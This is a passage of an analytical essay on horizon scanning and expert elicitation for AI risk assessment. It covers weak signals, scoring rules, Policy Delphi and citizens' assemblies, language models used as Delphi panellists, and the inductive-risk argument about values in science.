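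Ansoff wanted managers to act before level 3. He distinguished six responses. A firm can raise its awareness, increase its flexibility or take direct action, and it can aim each of these at the outside world or at itself. With only a weak signal, the power company could follow reports of new malware and find out which of its plants rely on the scanners. It could also train staff to run those plants by hand, which would help in any long computer failure. Replacing every scanner can wait until the company knows more. On Mankelwicz and Kitahara's reading, Ansoff thought managers often notice weak signals but search too little and too late.

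Some later writers define a weak signal by what it turns into. For example, *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) adopts a definition in which a weak signal is a barely perceptible factor of change that will become a strong trend. On that definition, calling something a weak signal is already a prediction, and nobody can be sure it is correct until the trend arrives. Ansoff's definition describes only what people know today, so it fits exploratory judgment better.

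Ilmola and Kuusi also describe three filters that, according to Ansoff, keep signals from influencing decisions. The surveillance filter is the set of methods an organisation uses to look for information. The mentality filter is its beliefs about how the world works, which lead people to dismiss whatever does not fit. The power filter operates when managers ignore or delay a signal because they would lose importance if it were true. Much of the procedure in a modern scan can be understood as a defence against these filters.

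### From 81 issues to 15

A group of conservation scientists has scanned for new threats and opportunities every year since 2009, on a budget of £9,000 a year, according to *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019). *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) describes one round in full.

Twenty core participants each suggested at least two issues that they thought were emerging, global and not widely known among conservationists. They consulted others, and at least 369 people contributed ideas. In a more recent scan, *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, experts also searched social media, podcasts and government reports. Software can cover far more text, but someone has to choose its search terms, and *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in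 South Africa* points out that a new issue may not have established keywords yet.

The organisers then merge duplicates. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, had 83 issues from 38 participants after this step, and merged eight of those into four in response to comments during scoring. Merging can change the result. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle and colleagues, 2017) warns that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" typically scores higher than a specific one because it contains many smaller issues. Yet after ten years of conservation scans, their organisers found that the most successful issues were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Unless the organisers keep all the issues at a similar level of detail, the scoring will favour broad ones.

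Next, participants score the issues in private. In the conservation scan, a score of 1,000 meant that an issue was poorly known and likely to have substantial environmental effects. A score of 1 meant either that the issue was well known or that it was unlikely to matter. Readers therefore can't tell from a low score whether an issue is a well-known danger that may need urgent work or a trivial one that needs none.

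Kemp and colleagues likewise asked for a single "suitability" score that combined plausibility, novelty and impact. They considered asking for the three separately but decided that this would burden participants for little benefit. They did ask participants a yes-or-no question about whether they had heard of each issue before. So even a purely exploratory exercise can merge different judgments. A likely but modest issue can score the same as a far-fetched but enormous one, although a forecasting team would probably overlook only the second.

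Roughly the highest-scoring half of the issues go forward to a discussion. Sutherland and colleagues kept 43 issues and assigned each one to two participants who had not proposed it, to research before the meeting. At the meeting, the proposer could not be among the first three people to speak. Kemp and colleagues used a similar rule, called the assigned participants "cynics", and gave each issue about ten minutes. Participants then scored everything again, still in confidence, so that nobody had to disagree openly with a senior colleague. Ilmola and Kuusi propose that this kind of group discussion deepens the analysis of each signal but narrows the range of signals selected, because it moves people towards a shared view of the world.

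Finally, the organisers publish the top issues, 15 in the conservation scan and 20 in the bioengineering one. Neither team published a ranking. Kemp and colleagues wanted to avoid false precision and grouped their issues by when they expected them to matter.

### What averaging throws away

Suppose ten reviewers score a signal from 1 to 9. Nine of them see nothing in it and give it 1. The tenth has worked on the technology in question and gives it 9. The mean is

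(9 × 1 + 9) ÷ 10 = 1.8

and the signal drops out. The tenth reviewer may be wrong, but a scan exists partly to pick up things that only one person in the room has noticed.

The conservation scan's method limits a lone enthusiast's influence even more, because it converts each person's scores to ranks before averaging. If 19 participants rank an issue 60th out of 81 and the twentieth ranks it first, its average rank improves only from 60 to about 57. The result is the same whether the twentieth person thought the issue slightly more important than the runner-up or a hundred times more important.

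An organiser could use other rules, and a few invented signals show how they differ.

| Ten reviewers' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 1s and one 9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Five 2s and five 8s | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Ten 5s | 5.0 | 0 | 5 |
| One 1 and nine 9s | 8.2 | 2.4 | 9 |

Selecting signals by their mean treats the second and third as equal, although the panel was divided over one and uninterested in the other. Adding every signal with a standard deviation above 2 brings in both the divisive signal and the one with a single champion. However, the standard deviation does not show the direction of disagreement, since the first and last rows have the same spread.

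A simpler rule keeps anything to which at least one reviewer gives a 9. This rescues the lone champion too, but it rescues a lot of rubbish with it. If each reviewer gives a careless 9 to 2% of worthless signals, a panel of ten will let through

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of them. With 38 reviewers, as in the bioengineering scan, the figure is 54%. Requiring two 9s cuts the ten-person figure to under 2%, but then the signal that only one expert understood is lost again.

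The most practical rule is probably to let each reviewer rescue a small, fixed number of signals that missed the cut, with a written reason for each. Ten reviewers with one rescue apiece can add at most ten signals. The limit encourages them to choose carefully, and the written reasons give the other reviewers something to check. Sutherland and colleagues did something close to this when they kept four issues that had missed the cut but that participants thought deserved another look. A rescue only gets a signal to the discussion stage, though, and the final 15 issues in their scan were still those with the best average ranks.

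As a different remedy, Kemp and colleagues secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates by proposing more speculative issues, and asked two others to argue against the dominant view at the workshop. Six of the nine speculative proposals reached the shortlist, and four of those reached the final list. The team calls this disproportionate success, but about half of all issues made the shortlist, and at that rate at least six of nine would make it by chance about a quarter of the time. The proposals were also barely more novel than average, since a mean of 68% of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. The experiment gives some reason to keep using devil's advocates, but it does not show that they solve the problem.

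### The price of catching more

Every rule that saves unusual signals also lets more false alarms through. Imagine 1,000 signals of which 10 are real, in the sense that they lead to something important. A scan catches 8 of the 10, which is very good. It also flags 10% of the other 990, or 99 signals. The share of its alarms that are real is

8 ÷ (8 + 99) ≈ 7%

The scan misses only two real signals, but it looks poor because real signals are so rare. If 100 of the 1,000 were real and the scan worked equally well, 47% of its alarms would be real.

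A second check raises the share of flagged signals that are real. If reviewers look at the 107 flagged signals again with the same success rates, they keep on average 6.4 of the real ones and 9.9 of the others, so 39% of the remaining signals are real. But the two checks together lose, on average, more than a third of the original ten real signals. The calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. Reviewers who share the first group's assumptions will tend to accept the same false signals and reject the same real ones, so there is good reason to bring in new people for the second check.

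Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone spends a day investigating each alarm, at a cost of £500, the total is £53,500, or about £6,700 for each of the eight real signals. That is cheap if even one of them is serious. If a regulator instead banned a product after each alarm, 99 of the bans would be needless. The practical case for Ansoff's graded responses is that a weak signal usually justifies reading, testing or a contingency plan, and seldom an action that is hard to reverse.

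### What counts as a hit

Evaluations of real scans report success rates much higher than 7%. *Ten Years On* (2019) reports how the conservation scan's organisers assessed their first list of 15 topics, drawn up in 2009. They judged from the scientific literature and news media that five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely salient and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged. Eleven of the 15 topics (73%) therefore had at least moderate effects.

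This is encouraging, but it covers only the issues that survived several rounds of selection, and the organisers assessed their own work. It also doesn't show what the scan missed. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that a fall in the proportion of emerging issues that nobody identified would be another measure of success. An easier test would be to follow the rejected issues as well. In the 2014 round, 66 of the 81 candidates did not make the final list. If rejected issues went on to matter about as often as selected ones, the scoring and the meeting in Cambridge would have added little to the original collecting.

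News coverage is also a doubtful measure of effects, because a published scan or an alarming but mistaken story can itself create attention. *Ten Years On* also reports that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of and involved in most of the issues since 2009. This is useful to know, but a scan or a mistaken story could have contributed to that change too.

Health services scan for new treatments and devices so that they can prepare to evaluate and pay for them. Their scans have a more definite outcome, namely whether a technology later receives a full assessment. Spain's network of assessment agencies, RedETS, identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis in which 31% of those from the network's main sources later had a full assessment, in each case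 about three years after the scan identified them. The figure may well rise, since technologies found near the end of the period had little time to be assessed. But it doesn't measure how many technologies that needed assessment the scan missed. An assessment also shows only that officials thought a technology worth examining, not that it proved useful.

Singapore's Agency for Care Effectiveness identified 1,703 technologies between 2020 and 2023. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared the ones the agency had examined in depth with ten trends chosen by Canada's equivalent agency. Agreement with another scan is quick to measure, but two agencies that read the same journals could agree closely and miss the same things.

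Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-running Delphi study on health in which 14 of 18 predicted developments proved accurate. This tests forecasting, and it would be unfair to judge every scan by it. Sutherland and colleagues say that an issue that will probably never become prominent can still deserve a place on the list if its effects could be large enough, so a 100% hit rate would suggest that the scanners had been too cautious.

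A warning that prevents harm can later be counted as a failed prediction. American food-safety regulators learned, partly from the 2012 conservation scan, that "sterile farming" could harm natural communities and ecosystems. If they act on this and prevent the harm, a review ten years later could record that the issue never emerged. Sutherland and colleagues argue that prompting such action may be the greatest value of scanning. A fair review would therefore record separately whether the outcome occurred, whether anyone acted on the warning, and whether the evidence at the time supported it. Even basic facts about scans are often hard to compare because, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) notes, the field has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners find, select and prioritise their signals.

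### AI agents, experts and laypeople

Horizon scans now include AI as a subject. New AI tools are among the 15 issues in BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. AI can also do some of the scanning. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compares risks proposed by language models with risks proposed by people. It covers four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers.

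Each participant filled in a Futures Wheel. They started from the AI use, listed its immediate consequences, asked what would follow from those, and then looked for effects on society as a whole. Six AI agents, assigned attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, did this independently, and the researchers repeated the exercise 30 times for each use. They also recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions. Separate panels of experts then judged, among other things, how likely each risk was and whether it was systemic, meaning roughly that it could spread widely through markets or society.

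| Source of the risks | Distinct risks per AI use | Share judged systemic |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 27–47 | 93% |
| People without AI help | 7–20 | 12–43%, and 100% in one case |
| People with AI help | 13–32 | 43–63% |

Without AI help, the experts named 7 to 17 risks per use, fewer than the laypeople's 14 to 20. Other experts rated the risks people named as less novel than the agents' but more likely and more severe. One panel of 120 rated the human lists and another of 170 rated the agents' list, so a small part of the difference could come from the raters.

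The gap in likelihood is roughly what one would expect, because a systemic risk comes at the end of a chain of events. If each of three steps has a 60% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. Ranking the combined list by likelihood would therefore tend to push the agents' contributions to the bottom, which would defeat the purpose of asking for them.

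The agents' lead in systemic risks is less impressive than it looks, because their instructions for the last round defined a systemic consequence and they wrote risks to fit the definition. One risk they listed for the companion chatbot was that cybersecurity threats multiply and disrupt international digital commerce, which could be said of almost any software. Seven specialists interviewed by the researchers set aside several risks as too general. One remarked that data breaches "happen all the time" with any AI.

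The same specialists said the agents' lists contained risks they had not considered, and added 19 of their own. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether a school or the police would hear of it. This path is short and specific, and a toy maker could test it next week. The agents had missed it, though they had listed broader risks such as the collapse of trust in educational institutions.

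Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should supply breadth and people judgment. That seems right, but the extra breadth creates work. Suppose agents add 2,000 signals to the earlier 1,000, and only five of the new ones are real. A scan with the same success rates would catch four more real signals and raise about 200 more false alarms. The share of alarms that are real would fall from 7% to 4%. The agents in the study ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. In trial runs, the larger GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences, so scans are unlikely to run short of candidates, but they may run short of people able to check them.

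Nobody can yet say whether the agents or the people were better at spotting what will happen. The study tested opinions about risks, not outcomes. Its likelihood ratings ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely" with no deadline, so they will be almost impossible to score later.

### What a scan may claim

Song and colleagues call forecasting AI's effects on society one of the most central goals of risk assessment, and a very challenging one. Horizon scanning cannot forecast these effects, but it is easy to present its results as forecasts. Two samples of self-rewriting malware may justify a warning, but calling such malware "a growing threat" makes a claim about frequency that two samples cannot support.

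Timing needs the same care. Kemp and colleagues make rough predictions when they group their issues under "within five years" or "5–10 years", and these should be labelled as predictions and checked later. Their entry on drugs and implants that enhance thinking also states that "regulatory frameworks are necessary". This normative judgment is probably sensible, but nothing in the scoring for plausibility, novelty and impact supports it.

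An issue's place on the list does not mean that it is more probable than a well-known danger, since scanners exclude well-known dangers on purpose. Absence from the list means even less. In the example with 1,000 signals, 2 of the 893 that the scan did not flag were real, so a signal that scanners examined and passed over was less likely than average to be real. But a danger that nobody submitted was never among the 1,000, so the scan gives no reason to think it unlikely.

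## Judgments of what is acceptable and who is responsible

A government with an accurate forecast of blackouts would still have to decide how many to accept, and after a good warning about new malware it would still have to decide who should pay for better defences. AI risk assessments often answer such questions in passing, with a word like "priority" or "must". Stating the answers properly takes about as much work as making a forecast, partly because people who call a risk "unacceptable" may mean any of several things.

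### Four kinds of normative judgment

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desired future | What sort of world do we want? | Hospitals and power stations can still run without AI. |
| Tolerability threshold | How much risk is too much without further safeguards? | A national blackout should have less than a 1% chance per year. |
| Distribution | Who may bear the harm, and who should get the benefit? | Rural homes should not lose power more often so that cities can have cheaper electricity. |
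| Duty to act | Who must do something, and what? | Developers must pay for outside testing. |

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A country could keep the risk of blackouts below its threshold and still let all the remaining blackouts fall on its poorest region. People can also agree on who should act but want quite different futures.

Tolerability thresholds are the easiest of the four to write down as numbers, which can hide how little anyone has done to justify them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' safety policies. One developer scored 34% for turning its risk tolerance into practical measures, but 0% for how it chose that tolerance. The graders found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept, or compared its choice with other industries' norms. A company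 can specify in some detail when a model needs more safeguards without explaining why the risk below that point is acceptable.

### Ways of asking

The Policy Delphi is a Delphi study designed to bring out opposing views. Murray Turoff introduced it in 1969, when most Delphi studies sought consensus among similar experts on technical questions. His chapter in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975) defines a policy issue as one with "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Experts can estimate an option's effects, but an issue that their analysis settled for everyone would no longer be a policy issue.

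The organisers of a policy Delphi recruit between ten and fifty people who represent the different interests. They state the issues, list the options and collect initial positions. They then ask for the reasons behind any disagreement, have the panel rate those reasons, and ask it to reassess the options. Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and rate each supporting argument for importance and for their confidence that it is true. They can decline to judge, but the scales have no neutral point, because Turoff wanted people to think an issue through far enough to take a side.

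To reveal splits that an average would hide, Turoff suggests a measure, credited to the planner Jerry Schneider, that adds up the gaps between every pair of groups. Suppose company staff, regulators and patients rate an option on a four-point scale where 1 is "very desirable", and the group averages are 1.5, 2.0 and 3.5:

0.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 4.0

Groups averaging 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4 would have the same overall average but score only 0.2. The measure shows that the groups differ but not why, and Turoff thought it essential to find out whether people disagreed because they lacked information or because their interests conflicted. A 1970 study of American civil defence partly addressed this by having panellists circle "could" or "could not" in some statements and "should" or "should not" in others. The Policy Delphi is still in use. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one with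 29 European AI experts.

Backcasting starts from a chosen future and works backwards to the present. A health ministry might want to ensure that, by 2035, no cyberattack can leave any hospital without power for more than an hour. Hospitals would then need their own generators by 2034, money to buy them by 2031, and a law providing that money by 2029. The normative judgment lies in the target rather than these steps, so a backcasting exercise needs to record who chose the target. The exercise can also change the target, because people who see what it would cost may decide that two hours without power would be acceptable.

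A weighting exercise asks people how much of one good they would give up for another. Suppose safeguard A would prevent ten days of blackouts a year but expose the private records of 50,000 people, while safeguard B would prevent four days and expose nobody. It is more useful to ask people how many people's records they would expose to prevent one day of blackout than to ask how much more important blackouts are than privacy, because an answer such as "twice as important" has no units. Someone who answers 10,000 should choose A, since its six extra days would justify exposing 60,000 people, while someone who answers 5,000 should choose B, since those days would justify exposing only 30,000. Few people have a ready answer, and the number they give may depend heavily on how the organisers ask the question.

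Citizens' assemblies give randomly chosen members of the public time to learn about an issue and discuss it. They can address all four kinds of normative judgment, though in practice they may not.

### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues contains the largest recent set of expert judgments about duties. Panellists rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven types of actor for each of 24 AI risks, using a five-point scale for each rating. Vulnerability combined an actor's exposure to AI systems with how badly the actor would suffer if something went wrong.

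AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers or employees subject to an AI system's decisions, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically had medians of 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly had medians of 2. Responsibility ratings were almost the reverse, with medians of 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI on nearly every risk and for governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) on most. Affected stakeholders mostly had medians of 2 or 3.

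Saeri and colleagues point out that this division is normal, as in aviation, where passengers are the most vulnerable to plane crashes but engineers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing them. They are more worried that AI lacks the liability rules and enforcement that give responsible parties in aviation a reason to act. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

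Panellists agreed most at the ends of the scale. In the study, a rating counted as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5 on a five-point scale) and only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because the median can be 5 only if at least half the panel answered 5.

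The responsibility ratings have a more serious weakness, which Saeri and colleagues concede. They asked a single question that combined who can act, who should act and who causes the harm. The panellists' comments suggest that different people answered different parts of it. One rated developers highly because "they decide the model design", which is about who causes the harm. Another called technology platforms "the best point of intervention", which is about who can act. A third wrote of governments that "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public", which is about who should act.

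These reasons lead to different policies. If developers score highly because only they can fix a problem, a government might require the fix and pay for it with public money. If they score highly because they cause the harm, the case for making them pay is stronger. The study also defines causal influence in two ways. Its introduction refers to actors who let harm happen by failing to act, while the definition used for the ratings refers to actors who cause or contribute to the harm. A regulator that never inspects anything would score highly under the first definition but perhaps not under the second.

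Asking every panellist all three questions would have tripled an already long section of the survey. Giving each panellist one of the three at random would produce a separate average for each question without adding to the panel's work. The averages would be less precise, though, since each question would have only about 11 answers for the risk that 34 experts rated.

### Disagreement that data could settle

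Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They describe its disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. Their example is whether suppliers of computing power should be held responsible for harm that arises when many AI systems interact. The answer depends on how much blame to assign to distant causes compared with near ones, which would not be settled by more data.

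The distinction is useful, but the study can't show that its own disagreements divide cleanly into factual and normative ones. Two people who give a cloud company different responsibility ratings may disagree about a factual question, such as whether the company could detect a dangerous use of its computers. The survey combined that question with the question of the company's duty, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is normative. Judgments of vulnerability are also partly normative. Someone who regards lost privacy as a serious injury will rate the public as more vulnerable than someone who counts only lost money, even if they agree about what will happen.

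A practical test is to ask panellists what evidence would change their rating. If a panellist who holds a cloud company responsible would lower its responsibility rating after learning that the company cannot see what its customers run, the disagreement is at least partly factual. If the rating would stay the same whatever the company could see, more research is unlikely to help resolve the disagreement.

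*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier Delphi study that sought agreement on what to do about AI. The researchers approached 231 experts and received 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020. The experts named familiar problems such as bias, lack of transparency and loss of privacy, but reached no clear consensus on how to address them. They rated education, investigative journalism and exchanging good practice among the highest of the proposed measures, but not legislation.

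Stahl and colleagues attribute the result to the ambiguity of AI as a subject, but the study's design probably contributed. In the second round, experts rated 52 measures from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. The averages were 3.99, 3.62 and 3.21, so the experts generally found the measures more desirable than probable. The researchers then averaged the three scores for each measure and sent only the top 15 measures to the final round. A law that scored 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability would average 3.3 and rank below a measure that scored 3.5 on everything. Legislation may therefore have ranked low partly because the experts doubted that governments would pass it, and not only because they doubted that governments should.

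The panel also had little chance to converge in the final round. At least 17 of the 43 respondents in that round had not given a usable answer in the previous one, and the task had changed from rating measures to choosing three. Newer work has not overturned the finding. Saeri and colleagues' panel often agreed about who should act, but the researchers did not ask which measures would work or which ones anyone should adopt.

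### Expert authority and public mandate

There is a reasonable case for asking experts about values. A person who doesn't know what a safeguard costs or prevents can hardly judge whether it is worth having. Experts may also notice duties that others would miss, because they know which company in a long supply chain could have stopped a harm.

Experts don't seem to weigh the risks of AI as other people do. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to regard humans as a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, perhaps because they know more. But they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. If experts do weigh risk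 differently, informing the public would not remove the whole difference, and a government that relied on experts alone would adopt their weighting as well as their knowledge.

The experts in this survey were less worried than the public, but people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may well be more worried. Neither group has a mandate to decide for everyone else. The panel of Saeri and colleagues was 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. This makeup matters more for judging who should bear harm than for judging whether a piece of malware works.

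The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a public deliberation held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 replies to a survey. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery selected 40 of them. The weighting was needed because 49% of these volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents. The lottery reduced the share to 37.5%, but it could not correct for differences between the people who replied and the roughly 90% who did not.

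The participants heard from experts and politicians, chose five main issues, set objectives for each and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted people to remain free not to use AI. Their proposal to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses is a judgment about distribution, and their proposal for a new federal office is a judgment about duties. But they didn't specify in any of the proposals how much risk would be tolerable. An assembly will probably not produce a threshold unless the organisers ask for one and give participants the figures they need to discuss it.

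Participants viewed AI more favourably after the event than before it. They may have learned something, or the organisers may have influenced them. An AI research centre ran the event, and one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people cannot easily judge what a lecture has left out. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) is more reassuring. It cites research finding that such assemblies deliberate well and that elites cannot easily manipulate them by how they frame the issue, and it reports that assemblies typically reach high rates of agreement. As with expert panels, that agreement is most informative when the proposal is specific enough for someone to object to it.

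Experts on the panel said developers should act, but few respondents to the survey before the assembly wanted technology companies to have the main responsibility for governing AI. Only 6% chose them, while 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% did not know. The comparison is rough, because respondents had to choose one actor and the question was about governing AI, not preventing harm. Both views could be right, since developers could act to prevent harm without being in charge of governance. The low support for companies may also reflect distrust, as only 10% of respondents had high trust in them to develop AI responsibly.

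Random selection gives an assembly some claim to represent the public, but no power to make binding decisions. The Swiss event was a research centre's initiative, and its proposals are advisory. In Ireland, The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a jury of 24 citizens made 25 recommendations about AI in healthcare, including strong legislation. In December 2025, according to the broadcaster RTÉ, a parliamentary committee called for a full citizens' assembly on AI. The request was repeated six months later, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. Even when governments ask for the public's views, those views may have little effect. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States, and found that much of what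 citizens said did not reach policy.

Experts should therefore supply part of this output. They can describe the options, estimate who would gain and lose, and argue for a threshold or a duty like anyone else. Their ratings are useful as proposals backed by reasons. But a body accountable to the people affected should decide how much risk to accept, and for whom. An assembly can help that body only if the body has to reply to it.

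### Averaging the ethics of language models

Khan and Prithula's 2025 technical report, *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, proposes removing people from most of this process by replacing the experts in a Delphi study with language models. They asked three models how strongly six things in education deserve protection when schools use generative AI. The models had to ignore the likelihood and severity of harm and score only "inherent" ethical entitlement, from 5 to 10. The researchers then gave each model the others' scores and reasons, had it revise its answers, and took the mean.

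| What deserves protection | Model 1, both rounds | Model 2, final | Model 3, final | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Truthful, reliable knowledge | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Society | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.67 |
| Data | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Teaching and assessment | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Institutions | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.67 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one model changed none of its answers and the other two ended within half a point of it on every item. The result is therefore close to a single model's first answer.

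The first-round scores also seem to contain a mistake. The published table lists Model 2's score for institutions as 5, but its revision note describes a reduction from 7. Its notes on four other items also start from scores that differ from the table, and its original reasons fit the notes better. If the notes are right, agreement before the models saw one another's answers was about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, not the reported 0.92.

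The weights are hard to interpret. Because 5 was the lowest permitted score, no institution could receive less than half the weight of a child, even if the models would have scored it lower. Nobody asked how much harm to a school would equal a given harm to a student, so a regulator who multiplied harms by these weights would be making trade-offs that no person or model had endorsed.

Suppose better-run studies found that many models agreed. Agreement among independent judges is evidence because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but language models often do make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten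 models that were grading answers. The standard formula for correlated judgments shows how much this matters:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Ten models therefore provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and three models with the same correlation about as much as two. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared errors. That works for grading, where somebody knows the right answers, but Khan and Prithula designed their method for questions that have no such answers, so nobody could correct the errors this way.

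Models can also reach the same moral judgments as people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to human annotators and several models. Three leading models each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions. They agreed with one another 91% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed among themselves. When judging everyday actions wrong, the models cited principles that overlapped with one another's by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 among the humans and 0.35 between humans and models. The human group was small, with three of five annotators answering each question. Even so, the models seem to have a narrower range of moral reasons than people, and averaging the models' answers would make minority views harder to find.

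Khan and Prithula acknowledge that language models lack lived experience and have weaker legitimacy in formal regulation, so they recommend the method for early exploration, followed by human review. This is sensible, since models can quickly produce arguments for a human panel to consider or reveal that a question is ambiguous. But they also expect long-term outcomes to show whether the weights are valid. Outcomes could show that neglecting reliable knowledge damages students, but they could not show that knowledge should get 9.5 points and society 8.67.

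If models did match what a well-informed public would conclude, their average judgment would be a prediction of that public's values. Researchers could test the prediction by asking a sample of the public, but the public would still not have made the decision.

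## How values enter forecasts and scans

Putting the forecast and the demand under different headings achieves less if the forecast already contains value judgments. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether researchers can keep values out of factual conclusions. Dressel's *Inductive risk* describes the disputed ideal that scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant "non-epistemic" value judgments when making genuinely scientific choices. Non-epistemic values concern matters such as safety, fairness or profit rather than truth and evidence. Under this ideal, a scientist may usually choose a topic because it might save lives, but may not let that hope influence the result.

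### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hicks, in *Elliott and Richards, Exploring Inductive Risk*, traces the argument back to William James in 1896, but most philosophers associate it with Richard Rudner's 1953 paper and Heather Douglas's more recent work. It runs as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
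2. No evidence makes a hypothesis about the world certain, so any acceptance may be a mistake.
3. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgment, so scientists make value judgments as scientists.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would want stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe.

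The same reasoning applies to someone testing whether an AI model gives attackers substantial help. Suppose that wrongly declaring the model harmless would do 99 times as much damage as wrongly declaring it dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is harmless, the tester should accept that it is harmless only when

(1 − p) × 99 < p × 1, so p > 99%

If the two mistakes were equally bad, any confidence above 50% would be enough. Two testers who are both 90% sure can therefore write opposite reports because they weigh the mistakes differently, even if they agree about the model.

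Douglas extended the argument to choices made earlier in the research. A 2000 paper discusses studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide a tumour risks needless regulation, while dismissing it risks leaving people exposed. Douglas's 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. A company's wish to sell dioxin-producing goods, for example, is no reason to believe that dioxin is safe. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, quotes Douglas as saying that social values are part of the ideal of scientific reasoning as well as of how scientists work.

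Richard Jeffrey had already attacked the first premise in 1956. He argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should assign them probabilities and leave decisions to others. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, so no single standard of proof would suit every user. His argument is the philosophical basis for separating a forecast from a demand. On this view, both testers should report 90% and let the regulator decide whether that is enough.

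Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 90%. Jeffrey seems right to resist this, because a person can be 90% confident without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But Douglas's slides raise a harder problem, because the tester has to take many things as given before reaching 90%, such as that the activity logs are complete and that the test tasks resemble real attacks. The tester could attach a probability to each of these assumptions, but would eventually have to accept some assumptions without one.

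The dispute continues. Isaac Levi distinguished believing a hypothesis from acting on it, so a tester could believe the model is harmless and still advise against releasing it. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, who also defends the argument, have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi.

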